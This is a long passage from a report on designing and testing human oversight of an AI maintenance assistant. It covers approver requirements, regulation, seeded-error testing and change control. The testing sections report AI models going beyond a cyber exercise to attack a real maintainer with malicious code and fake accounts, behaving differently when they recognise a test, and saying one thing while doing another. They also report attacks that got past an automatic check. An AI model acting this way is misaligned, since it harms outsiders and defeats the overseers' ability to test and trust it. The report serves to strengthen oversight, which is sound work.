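All the minimums and targets are assumed for this example, apart from the borrowed 70 per cent ceiling. Each still needs a rationale. The check would escalate about two seriously harmful reversible actions a day, so an approver team that rejected 90 per cent of them would still release about one a week. The company has to decide whether it can repair that much damage.

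The stopping time depends on how quickly a session acts. At the desk, each session takes an action about every two minutes. If a warning appears at a random moment, an approver who needs 30 seconds has a one in four chance of being too late to prevent the next action. At ten seconds, the chance falls to one in twelve. The requirement covers running scripts because a script could keep deleting files after the session stops.

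The planned workload is 36 minutes an hour for each approver, which is exactly the 60 per cent target. If only one approver is present, the manager has to cut sessions to 11, because a twelfth would take that person over the 70 per cent limit.

The company also needs a limit on how many sound actions approvers reject, as in the training objective. Simpkiss advises against combining several demands in one requirement, so this limit should be a separate requirement, though evaluators can measure both on the same cases.

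Approvers may not be able to meet the detection requirement. Untrained people in experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan fell well short of 90 per cent. Training might close the gap, but nobody has shown that it does. If approvers fall short in testing, the company should change the design, for example by making the check's blocks final, before it considers lowering the minimum.

### What regulators ask for

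Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article sets no catch rate or stopping time, so a provider has to work out what "effectively" means for its own product.

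Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

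The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to describe how providers can comply. But Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that lawmakers dropped a proposal to link the dates to those standards, so the obligations will apply even if the standards are late. A provider that waits for the standards to define effective oversight could run out of time to comply.

An assistant that clears server space would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, though that could change if the company also used it to screen job applicants. Organisations using AI in the EU already have a more modest duty to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with it, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). General lessons about AI might help to meet that duty, but they would not teach an approver details of the company's own systems, such as the fact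 that payroll reads a folder every Friday.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to HSI in its proposals for AI in aviation. Its 2024 concept paper distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and more advanced automation. For the first two, EASA asks applicants to identify each end user, that person's tasks, and how the work is divided between them and the AI. The paper also includes objectives for explanations and for managing human error. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI. The desk doesn't have to follow any of this, but an applicant who had done a task analysis and function allocation would already have much of what EASA asks for.

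The Pentagon has detailed principles for human oversight but does not require programmes to write a document that applies them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying custom software. They invented a programme in which AI recommends military targets and a person decides, then followed it through the planning stage. At each point, they checked whether the guidance specified what the programme office had to write, who was responsible and what a reviewer had to approve.

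Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on testing AI as "explicit" but the guidance on human oversight as only "partial". The Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy cover accountability and the ability to override a system. But the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan, and it doesn't require reviewers to confirm, before development begins, that a person can override the system. For comparison, Lugo and Davis followed an ordinary flight-planning program through the same process. The usual documents were enough for that program because a user could check its routes against known rules and data.

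One analyst made all the ratings, and the study covered written guidance for an invented programme, so it does not show that real programmes neglect oversight. The Pentagon's HSI instruction also applies to software programmes, so an HSI plan could include the missing oversight requirements, but the current guidance leaves that decision to each programme office.

### Does the extra work pay for itself?

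The Department of Defense describes the payoff from HSI as "enormous". The most impressive example in Booher's report is the Comanche helicopter. The Army estimated that MANPRINT, its HSI programme, would avoid $3.29 billion in costs over the Comanche's 20-year service life. Of this, $2.67 billion would come from needing fewer people, $0.44 billion from personnel and training, and $0.18 billion from fewer deaths, injuries and health hazards.

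The Army calculated these savings by comparing the Comanche with the two older helicopters it was meant to replace. A newer helicopter with more reliable parts might have needed fewer maintainers even without MANPRINT. Booher acknowledges that the analysts could not always separate the effect of MANPRINT from that of work on reliability and logistics. The report also gives two returns on the money spent, 43.9 to 1 and 122 to 1, and the higher one leaves out the cost of MANPRINT work during the design stage.

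The people who made the estimate were not independent. Booher had directed the Army's MANPRINT office (Garamone, 1998, *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology*). James Minninger, the lead author of the 1995 study behind the figures, had managed MANPRINT for the Comanche. His team had to develop its own process for estimating the helicopter's manpower because the Army had no guidance, according to *Army manpower estimate expert brings Human Systems Integration, veteran knowledge*, an article about his career.

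The forecast savings never arrived because the Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, after 22 years and $6.9 billion. Time reports that the Army received no helicopters apart from two early prototypes, so nobody could compare the forecast with the actual cost of running a fleet. The cancellation doesn't show that the MANPRINT work was bad, since the Army may no longer want a helicopter even if its cockpit is well designed.

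Booher's figure for the Apache Longbow, another attack helicopter, has a different problem. The helicopter's contractor analysed five of 80 design corrections and estimated that they would avoid $16.8 million in costs. Booher assumed the five were typical and multiplied by 16 to get $268.8 million for all 80. But a chart in the same report labels the five "high payoff", and one of them accounted for more than half of the $16.8 million.

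The evidence from the Fox, a vehicle that detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination, is more persuasive because the benefit came quickly. The Army had cut the crew from four to three and given it more to do, and an operational assessment found the vehicle unsuitable. Analysts then used computer models to combine two crew positions into one workstation, and predicted that missions would take 12 per cent less time than with the failed design. The work took four months and cost $60,000. Booher estimates that it saved $2 million to $4 million, mainly in testing, and saved the programme from being cancelled. This is one favourable case, but the desk could make a similar comparison by testing a new display with a few approvers before hiring more.

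Studies of many programmes have found weaker links. Algarín (2016), in *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, counted HSI-related words in 546 documents from 16 weapons programmes. Documents with a higher share of words about manpower, personnel and training tended to come from programmes with fewer schedule breaches and, on two measures, fewer cost overruns. On a third cost measure, a higher share was associated with more overspending. The statistical models explained little of the variation, and the word list included "management" and "operational", which can appear in documents unrelated to HSI.

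In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, Ratanaphruks (2026) used public sources to score ten military software programmes. Programmes whose contracts and development methods allowed more contact with users tended to have better results. The sample is small, and newer programmes may have scored well partly because there had been less time for their faults to appear. Neither study can show whether HSI caused the better results or whether well-run programmes did more of it.

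Ratanaphruks also offers an explanation for the common complaint that HSI is an afterthought. Pentagon policy requires HSI, but requests for bids often do not mention it, so a bidder that includes user research has a higher price than one that leaves it out. When users later find problems, the programme has to pay to change a finished product.

The Comanche programme avoided this by giving MANPRINT and training 17.5 per cent of the marks when it compared bids, the same share as reliability and logistics. The desk's company can do something similar when it buys an assistant. Approvers can stop a running script within 30 seconds only if the supplier's software can interrupt one, so the company should make the 30-second stop a requirement in the invitation to bid and ask each supplier to demonstrate it before signing a contract.

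## Testing whether the oversight works

A supplier can demonstrate the 30-second stop in an afternoon. It is harder to find out whether the desk's approvers will reject 90 per cent of the seriously harmful actions that reach them, because such actions are rare and aren't labelled as harmful when they arrive. The company therefore has to design a test in which it already knows which actions should be rejected.

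### Testing a system with people in it

An HSI test covers the equipment together with the people who will use it, so the participants have to resemble the eventual users. If a programme tests with its best crew, or with the engineers who designed the screens, it learns how the system performs for people who already understand it. At the maintenance desk, the participants should be technicians who have just finished the approvers' course, including some who barely passed.

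Johns Hopkins APL (2022) describes an Army technology that reached soldiers with key functions that were hard to use. The analysis of users' tasks had been incomplete, and there was no requirement that a person be able to carry the technology. Heather James, an engineer at the laboratory, said the designers had not considered how human performance would affect the whole system.

The tests also have to take place under realistic conditions. The National Academies cite an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The clinics' working conditions caused the problems, which researchers discovered only in the field. The desk should test its approvers on a quiet afternoon, during the month-end payroll run, and in a simulated server failure with colleagues phoning to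 ask what is wrong.

Testers use questionnaires and interviews alongside records of what people did, because each can mislead without the others. Suppose two approvers allow the deletion of "exports_old". One never saw the line about payroll, while the other saw it and assumed the requester knew about it. Their records look identical, but the first case calls for a better display and the second for a rule about whom to ask. Questionnaires can mislead because approvers can feel in control while missing harmful actions, as people did in Yan's experiment.

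The table sets out what a test of the desk has to cover, grouped by what the approver must do.

| The approver must | What to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what a session is doing | Situation awareness and mental model | Freeze the screen and ask questions; have the approver predict the next action |
| Rely on the check only when it is right | Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches actual reliability | Compare decisions in cases where the check is right and where it is wrong |
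| Step in | Time to stop a session; whether the approver feels free to do so | Timed trials, then interviews |
| Work with system owners | Whether questions reach the right person and get an answer in time | Exercises in which some owners are busy or mistaken |
| Keep this up for a whole shift | Workload and fatigue | Questionnaires, and catch rates for each hour |

### What was missing in 2022

When the National Academies reviewed HSI for the US Air Force in 2022, they found that engineers had rarely applied its methods to people working with AI. Most AI development took place in research settings or in industries where HSI was uncommon. Developers seldom studied the setting in which people would use a system, and they had little guidance on testing how people and AI perform together near the limits of what the AI can do.

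The committee also found that most of the literature on writing requirements assumed deterministic software, which behaves the same way every time, so testers can establish when it performs badly. The committee thought that neither traditional systems engineering nor its more psychological branch had worked out how to handle machine learning.

The Pentagon has since supplied much of the missing guidance. In May 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced four frameworks for testing AI, which cover the model, human-systems integration (HSI), integration with other systems, and operational use (CDAO, 2024). HSI testing therefore has its own guide, separate from the one for testing the model. The desk needs both kinds of test, because approvers can release something even after a good check has flagged it.

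The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) sets out procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust, human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour among the critical areas for testing during development. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow.

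The 2022 finding that guidance was scarce is therefore out of date, at least for American defence programmes. But Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that human factors tests still need adapting for AI that requires monitoring after deployment, and that users should take part throughout a system's life. The Academies' list of gaps also did not include models that can recognise when they are being tested, which has since become a serious difficulty.

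### Human Readiness Levels

Engineers have long used a nine-level scale to describe how mature a technology is. The Human Readiness Level scale, which the American National Standards Institute approved in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400, similarly describes how ready a system is for human use. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, the standard includes questions for evaluators, criteria for leaving each level and examples of suitable evidence.

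The left side of the table condenses the levels as quoted in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025). The last column applies them to the desk.

| Level | What the standard requires | What the desk would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human performance and behaviour observed | Evidence on how people approve commands and what they miss |
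| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines defined | An outline of who oversees what, and rules for the display |
| 3 | Human-centred requirements established | Figures for detection, stopping time, workload and staffing |
| 4 | Modelling, tests of part of the job and trade studies completed | The staffing model, the comparison of designs, and trials of single steps such as reading a script |
| 5 | Prototypes evaluated in simulations of part of the job | Approvers decide recorded escalations on a prototype display |
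| 6 | Mature design demonstrated in a realistic simulation or the real setting | Twenty live sessions on a copy of the company's systems, with system owners to call |
| 7 | Design tested in the operational setting with representative users | Real requests from one department, with known errors planted among them |
| 8 | Completed system tested and approved in real operations | Every department's requests, with all requirements met and a named manager's approval |
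| 9 | Successful use across the full range of conditions, with systematic monitoring | A record that includes payroll weeks, server failures and staff leave |

The desk has reached level 3 on this scale. It also has the calculations for level 4, but no approver has yet tried any part of the job. A company that put the assistant into service now would skip five levels, even if the assistant itself were ready.

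The scale has limits as a safeguard. Handley notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard does not set out a process for producing the evidence. The standard relies on an organisation's existing HSI policies, which many organisations lack. A level also shows that someone has done a test, but not how demanding the test was.

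Yalim and Handley adapt the scale to AI by requiring evidence about both the model and the people at every level. Their example is a model that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs to do first. To leave level 1, the developers must identify the failure records the model needs and study the tasks of the engineers and managers who will use its rankings. At level 4, they must train the model to a set standard and try out a preliminary version with maintenance staff. Under this rule, a good score for the desk's automatic check would not make up for missing evidence about the approvers. The example shows how to apply the levels, but it does not show whether systems that pass them work better. The model in the example also only ranks jobs for people, so it is easier to oversee than an assistant that carries them out.

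### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known fault that testers plant among real work. The desk's testers can create these faults the way its trainers create practice cases. Before testers use a case, two people who know the system should independently conclude that it is harmful and that an approver could tell this from the information available. Otherwise the test may count a reasonable decision as a miss.

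The desk software then shows the seeded action in the ordinary queue and prevents it from running, whatever the approver decides. The testers also plant sound actions that look suspicious, such as deleting an old folder that really is unused, to measure how often the approver wrongly rejects them.

Approvers should know that the company plants errors but not when. They also need to hear about their mistakes, preferably at the end of the shift, because someone who has just learned that an action was a test may relax for the next hour. The testers record the results and the baseline, which includes the model version, the permissions and the display.

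The test must include different kinds of errors. Fifty deletions of the wrong folder would show how well approvers notice wrong folders, but not how well they notice errors in scripts or leaks that build up over several prompts. Testers should also report results for each approver. If four people catch everything and a fifth catches half, the team's average is 90 per cent, but a harmful action that reaches the fifth person still has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead.

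### How many errors are enough

Suppose approvers catch every seeded error in a test. That could be luck, and the number of errors determines how much luck it would take. If their true catch rate is *c*, the probability of catching *n* errors in a row is *c* multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers usually want this probability to be no more than 5 per cent:

cⁿ ≤ 0.05

If the true catch rate is 80 per cent, the chance of catching 14 in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent. Catching all 14 therefore supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 80 per cent. The table gives the numbers for higher rates and for a test that allows one miss.

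| Catch rate to support | Errors needed with no miss | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The desk's detection requirement is at least 90 per cent, so testing it requires at least 29 seeded errors. By the same calculation, the company needs 59 successful stops in a row to show that approvers stop a session within 30 seconds in 95 per cent of trials.

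A short test often fails good approvers. A team that catches 98 per cent of harmful actions, the target in the requirement, would still miss at least one of 29 planted errors, and so fail, 44 per cent of the time. Planting 61 errors and allowing up to two misses supports the same claim of a 90 per cent catch rate, and the good team would fail only about 12 per cent of the time. The company has to choose the number of errors and the permitted misses before the test starts. If it keeps adding errors until the approvers pass, the confidence figure is no longer valid.

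### Why frequent errors flatter the approver

If the company planted no harmful actions and approvers reviewed every prompt, they would have to review about 59,000 prompts to see 59 harmful actions, because only one in 1,000 is harmful. The whole desk receives that many prompts in 12 days, and one approver spending six hours a day at the screen would need 82 working days to review them. Someone would also have to investigate all 59,000 actions to find out which were harmful.

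Planting one error in every 20 prompts would produce 59 errors in about two hours. But each approver would then encounter one every ten minutes instead of about once a shift, and would expect the next one. People who expect harm look harder and need less evidence to reject something. Anthropic's testers probably caught so much less than people in the other experiments partly because they expected harm less.

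Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers a partial correction. It separates how well a person can tell harmful actions from sound ones, written *d′*, from how willing they are to reject:

d′ = z(share of harmful actions rejected) − z(share of sound actions rejected)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For 50 per cent it is 0, for 90 per cent it is 1.28, and for 2 per cent it is −2.05. Suppose approvers reject 90 per cent of the seeded errors and 2 per cent of sound actions during the test, so *d′* is 1.28 + 2.05 = 3.33. On ordinary days, they reject only 0.2 per cent of sound actions, for which *z* is −2.88. If they can still tell harmful actions from sound ones equally well, *d′* stays the same and *z* for harmful actions is 3.33 − 2.88 = 0.45. They would then catch about 67 per cent of harmful actions,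 well below the 90 per cent in the test.

The estimate assumes that approvers read just as carefully on a quiet day but are more willing to approve. If they have stopped reading the commands, *d′* falls too, and the true catch rate is below 67 per cent. The company can check this by planting one error in 1,000 prompts for 12 days, which doubles the number of harmful actions but keeps them rare, and yields about 58 results for the team. The faster test is still useful for comparing displays or finding individuals who need more training.

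The automatic check makes this problem smaller. About one escalation in 22 is seriously harmful, so approvers already expect to see some. If the company plants four more harmful ones a day, the share rises to about one in 12, and the company will collect 29 results in just over a week. The correction will still be necessary, but it will be smaller.

### When the same request gives different results

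Testers also have to examine the assistant, which can respond differently to identical input. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows how much its responses can vary. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

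Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If every run carried the same risk, a tester would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run and about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in five.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They restarted the session just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work. In one version, the summary included an instruction not to attack and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

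A rate of three in 25 is 12 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent. A tester needs 24 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 12 per cent of runs. The number of runs should therefore depend on how rare a failure the company needs to find. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps with this. *Updates on AISI's work* describes it as continuing to run tests where uncertainty is high and stopping once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

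When testing the desk, it helps to separate changes in the assistant's behavior from differences between approvers. Testers can compare approvers using recordings, so that everyone judges the same actions. With live sessions alone, one approver may score better only because the assistant behaved better that day. Testers can also run live sessions many times from the same starting point to see what range of actions approvers might face.

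### When the model recognises the test

More test runs do not help if the assistant behaves differently because it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models simulated cybersecurity exercises based on 100 scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
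|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but their reasoning also mentioned far more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Such mentions appeared in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

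Some evidence supports the more hopeful reading. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, the main justification in their reasoning was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might well produce the same reasoning.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model may act more recklessly if it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic replayed a similar incident with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both did harm less often than Mythos 5 had, and whenever they did, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for the real world.

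Testers have to watch the assistant do the work despite these problems, because its answers about what it would do may not match its actions. In the replay, Mythos 5 continued attacking in every run when the summary included all 16 clarifications but no explicit instruction not to attack. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it usually stated that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some of them it nearly disappeared when the researchers worded the question differently.

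### What a joint exercise can still establish

The harm that reaches the company's systems depends on how many harmful actions the assistant proposes and what share of them the approvers miss. An exercise that tests the assistant and approvers together measures the product of these two numbers. That result can be badly wrong if the assistant recognises the exercise. Suppose it would normally propose ten harmful actions in 10,000 but proposes only two under test. Approvers who catch 67 per cent of harmful actions would stop both about 45 per cent of the time, and the exercise would then show no harm. In ordinary work, the same approvers would let through about three of the ten.

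The company can still use much of the evidence, provided it keeps the parts separate.

| Result | How far to trust it if the assistant may have recognised the test |
|---|---|
| Approvers' catch rate on seeded errors | It holds for the kinds of error planted, because the assistant did not choose them |
| Time to stop a session | It holds for the kinds of session and script tested |
| Permissions | They hold if testers attempt the forbidden actions themselves |
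| Harmful actions by the assistant | They count as evidence of a problem |
| No harmful actions by the assistant | Weak evidence of safety |
| Approvers' workload | Possibly too low, because a cautious assistant causes fewer escalations |
| A lower rate of harm than the previous version | Doubtful unless recognition was equally common in both |

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so a model calling a setting simulated does not show that it would behave better in real work.

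Seeded errors only partly avoid the problem of the assistant recognizing a test, because an assistant that does not suspect one may do harm in ways the testers did not think to plant. In the replay, when researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that did not support its conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. The desk should therefore plant harmful actions with equally plausible but faulty explanations, such as a note that a folder must be unused because no employee's name appears in it.

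The company also needs some idea of whether the assistant recognised the exercise as a test. AISI could read the models' full reasoning. A customer may not be able to, but can ask the assistant at the end of an exercise what it thinks the session was for. Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers to such a question, but raised the idea in its own reasoning in 2 per cent of runs. The question may have prompted some of that suspicion, so the higher figure does not show that the model had recognised the test while working.

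To estimate how often the assistant proposes harmful actions, the company has to rely mainly on audits of real sessions. It should choose the sessions at random and include actions that the check and the approvers allowed, because counting only the actions they stopped would leave out the harmful ones they missed.

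## Keeping oversight valid when the model or its users change

Test results describe the desk on the day of the test. If the supplier then replaces the model, or employees find ways around the prompts, approvers may hold a qualification for a job that has changed. Defence and aerospace engineers handle this with configuration control, which ties each test result to an exact description of the system and requires someone to assess every departure from it.

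### Baselines and changes

NASA's systems engineering guidance describes a baseline as an agreed description of a product's attributes at one point in time. Anyone who wants to change the product submits a proposal to a control board, whose members represent the affected groups and can make commitments on their behalf. If the board approves, engineers make the change, verify it and update the records. A change counts as major if it has a significant impact on, for example, safety, cost or the training of operators and maintainers. A change that requires significant retraining can therefore be major even if the equipment performs exactly as before.

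In civil aviation, a board at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works out how much pilots must relearn. FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains how it compares a modified aircraft with a base aircraft. If the differences do not affect safety or the knowledge, skills and abilities pilots need, they require no extra training. Otherwise the board assigns one of five levels:

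- A: pilots read about the change;
- B: they receive instruction, such as a lecture or a computer course;
- C: they practise on a device that reproduces the affected system;
- D: they practise whole manoeuvres in real time on a training device;
- E: they train in a full flight simulator, and may need a separate qualification.

A written notice to pilots is enough for a minor change if forgetting the notice or never reading it would not make flying less safe. The desk can use the same test. An email is enough to announce a new colour scheme, but not that payroll now reads a different folder.

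The FAA also tells evaluators to consider the total of all changes over an aircraft's design life. Otherwise a manufacturer could make a series of small changes and end up with an aircraft very different from the one pilots first trained on. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that, under a law passed after the 737 MAX accidents, these evaluations must include airline pilots with varying levels of experience. The desk should likewise test a change with both new and long-serving approvers, since long-serving approvers have habits that suited the old version.

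### Why an AI assistant strains the method

The desk's baseline has to cover everything that could alter what the assistant does or what approvers notice:

- the model version and its settings;
- the assistant's standing instructions, tools and permissions;
- the automatic check and its rules;
- the documents and data the assistant reads;
- the approvers' display, training and staffing;
- any permissions that users have set for themselves.

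Settings belong on the list because they can change results without a new model. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's Neon model scored 33.4 per cent on one benchmark at its "high" effort setting and 28.0 per cent at the higher "xhigh" setting. Changes to source material can also affect results. If someone adds a page to the company's internal guide saying that folders untouched for 30 days are safe to delete, the assistant may propose more deletions even though nobody has changed the software.

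Aircraft engineers can often show that a change affects only part of the machine, so they do not have to retest the wing after installing a new radio. The effects of retraining a model cannot be isolated in this way. An update that improves its scripts may also change how it interprets a vague request, and the supplier's release notes may not mention this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and opacity among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It adds that rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from particular tests. Its first edition left the specific problems of testing generative AI to later editions.

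An update can also make a model worse. According to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025), the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the March version in some evaluations, and Google fixed this in June. An assistant that automatically used the latest version would have been worse at some tasks until the fix.

Published test results go out of date for the same reason. In August 2026, Anthropic reported how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resisted malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. It named the exact version of each product and warned that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

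### Releases and the 12-day test

Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. The three gaps between those releases averaged at most about 12 working days, which is as long as the desk's test with rare seeded errors takes. A desk that adopted every release would finish testing each model at about the time the next one appeared.

Other periods were slower. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes releases about five weeks apart on average. In the same period, Google's flagship model, due in June, had not arrived by early September. The company deploying the assistant therefore cannot plan its testing around a supplier's schedule.

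The company does not have to adopt every new release, but lower costs will put pressure on it to switch. Neon at high effort, for example, matched its predecessor Carbon on Artificial Analysis' overall index at less than half the standard cost per task. The company should ask suppliers for the right to stay on a named version and for notice before they withdraw it. Without these terms, a supplier could replace the model before the desk has tested the new one.

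### When a better model makes oversight worse

When a model makes fewer mistakes, approvers can become worse at catching those that remain, because they get less practice and have more reason to trust the next action.

Suppose approvers receive two seriously harmful reversible actions a day and reject 90 per cent of them, so one goes ahead about every five working days. A new model then halves the number they receive to one a day. If the approvers become complacent and their catch rate falls to 80 per cent, as many harmful actions go ahead as before. If it falls further, the harm increases despite the better model. Complacency does the most harm where oversight was good to begin with. With overseers as weak as Anthropic's testers, who already missed 86 per cent, halving the number of harmful actions would reduce the harm even if they went on to miss everything.

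Overseers can also lose the warning signs they relied on. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. An approver's habit of distrusting clumsy descriptions will help less when the model writes well. Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on the overall index but had the highest presentation score of any model tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor, so overseers lost a different warning sign.

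When a model or an automatic check changes, new kinds of error can replace the old ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study which found that efforts to improve models' reasoning increased "tool hallucination", in which a model invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong details or misreports its output. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. On a new set of attacks, the stronger check caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one caught. If the old check missed 120 attacks in 1,000, the new one would miss about 78, including about 18 that the old one stopped. Approvers who had learned where the old check was weak would not expect those 18. Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the check, so the rates in ordinary work would differ.

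A new model can also produce more text to read. At its highest setting, Neon used about 15 per cent more tokens per task than Carbon and produced about 110 tokens a second, compared with Carbon's 57.

These changes in the models and the check were measured. Anthropic also measured a fall in its testers' catch rate, but the rate fell as they answered more prompts, not as errors became rarer. The claim that approvers become less careful after an upgrade is an inference from such results and from older research on automation. Mitchell and colleagues review and argue from this research but did not run an experiment. The company can test the inference at its own desk by planting the same kinds of error shortly before an upgrade and again three months later.

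### When the users change

An approved oversight procedure can become invalid even if the model stays the same, because users can change how they use it. Anthropic reported that 49.5 per cent of Claude Code's command-line users had a standing permission for system commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5 per cent of users allowed every system command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

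These figures show settings, not whether those settings caused harm. Each choice may have been reasonable at the time, because someone who has approved the same test script forty times learns little from the forty-first prompt. But a standing permission remains after its original purpose has gone, so oversight can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it.

Suppose a quarter of the maintenance desk's 20 sessions also began with prompts switched off. Approvers who reviewed every remaining prompt and caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions among them would stop only 67.5 per cent of the total, because they would never see the quarter that raised no prompts. Their test score would still be 90 per cent, since the desk seeds errors only in the queue they see.

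Drift can look like an improvement. If long scripts have raised the number of approvers needed from five to seven, a rule that lets all scripts run without approval would bring it back to five. The manager would see shorter queues and less tired staff, but the actions that are hardest to judge would run unread.

Suppliers also alter oversight when they change a product's default settings. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Customers make adjustments too; *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how teams at the healthcare company Garner Health learned to make the check more or less permissive for their work. A catch rate measured under one set of rules may not apply under another.

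Old permissions can also return unexpectedly. Claude Code suspends the broadest ones in auto mode, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure so that he can verify each action by hand. If someone doing this had previously allowed all Python commands, a Python script could run without a prompt even though they had left auto mode to check every action.

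The desk should therefore store standing permissions centrally, give each one an expiry date and block them for shared systems. It should also find out why people wanted them. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If the desk deletes the permissions but keeps the needless prompts, people will look for another way to avoid them.

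### A change procedure for the desk

The desk manager can chair a small control board with an approver, a system owner and the person who maintains the assistant. The numbers in the procedure below are assumptions, except those from the desk's earlier calculations.

| Type of change | Examples | Test | What approvers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the assistant's actions or the approver's job | A corrected spelling on a screen; a new storage disk | None, but the board records it | A notice, if anything |
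| Limited effect | A new standing instruction; a tool with no wider permissions; a revised rule in the check | Short set: catch at least 13 of 14 seeded errors | A demonstration and a few practice cases |
| Broad or unknown effect | A new model version; access to another system; a change in who can lift a block | Full requalification | New training scenarios, followed by the approvers' test |

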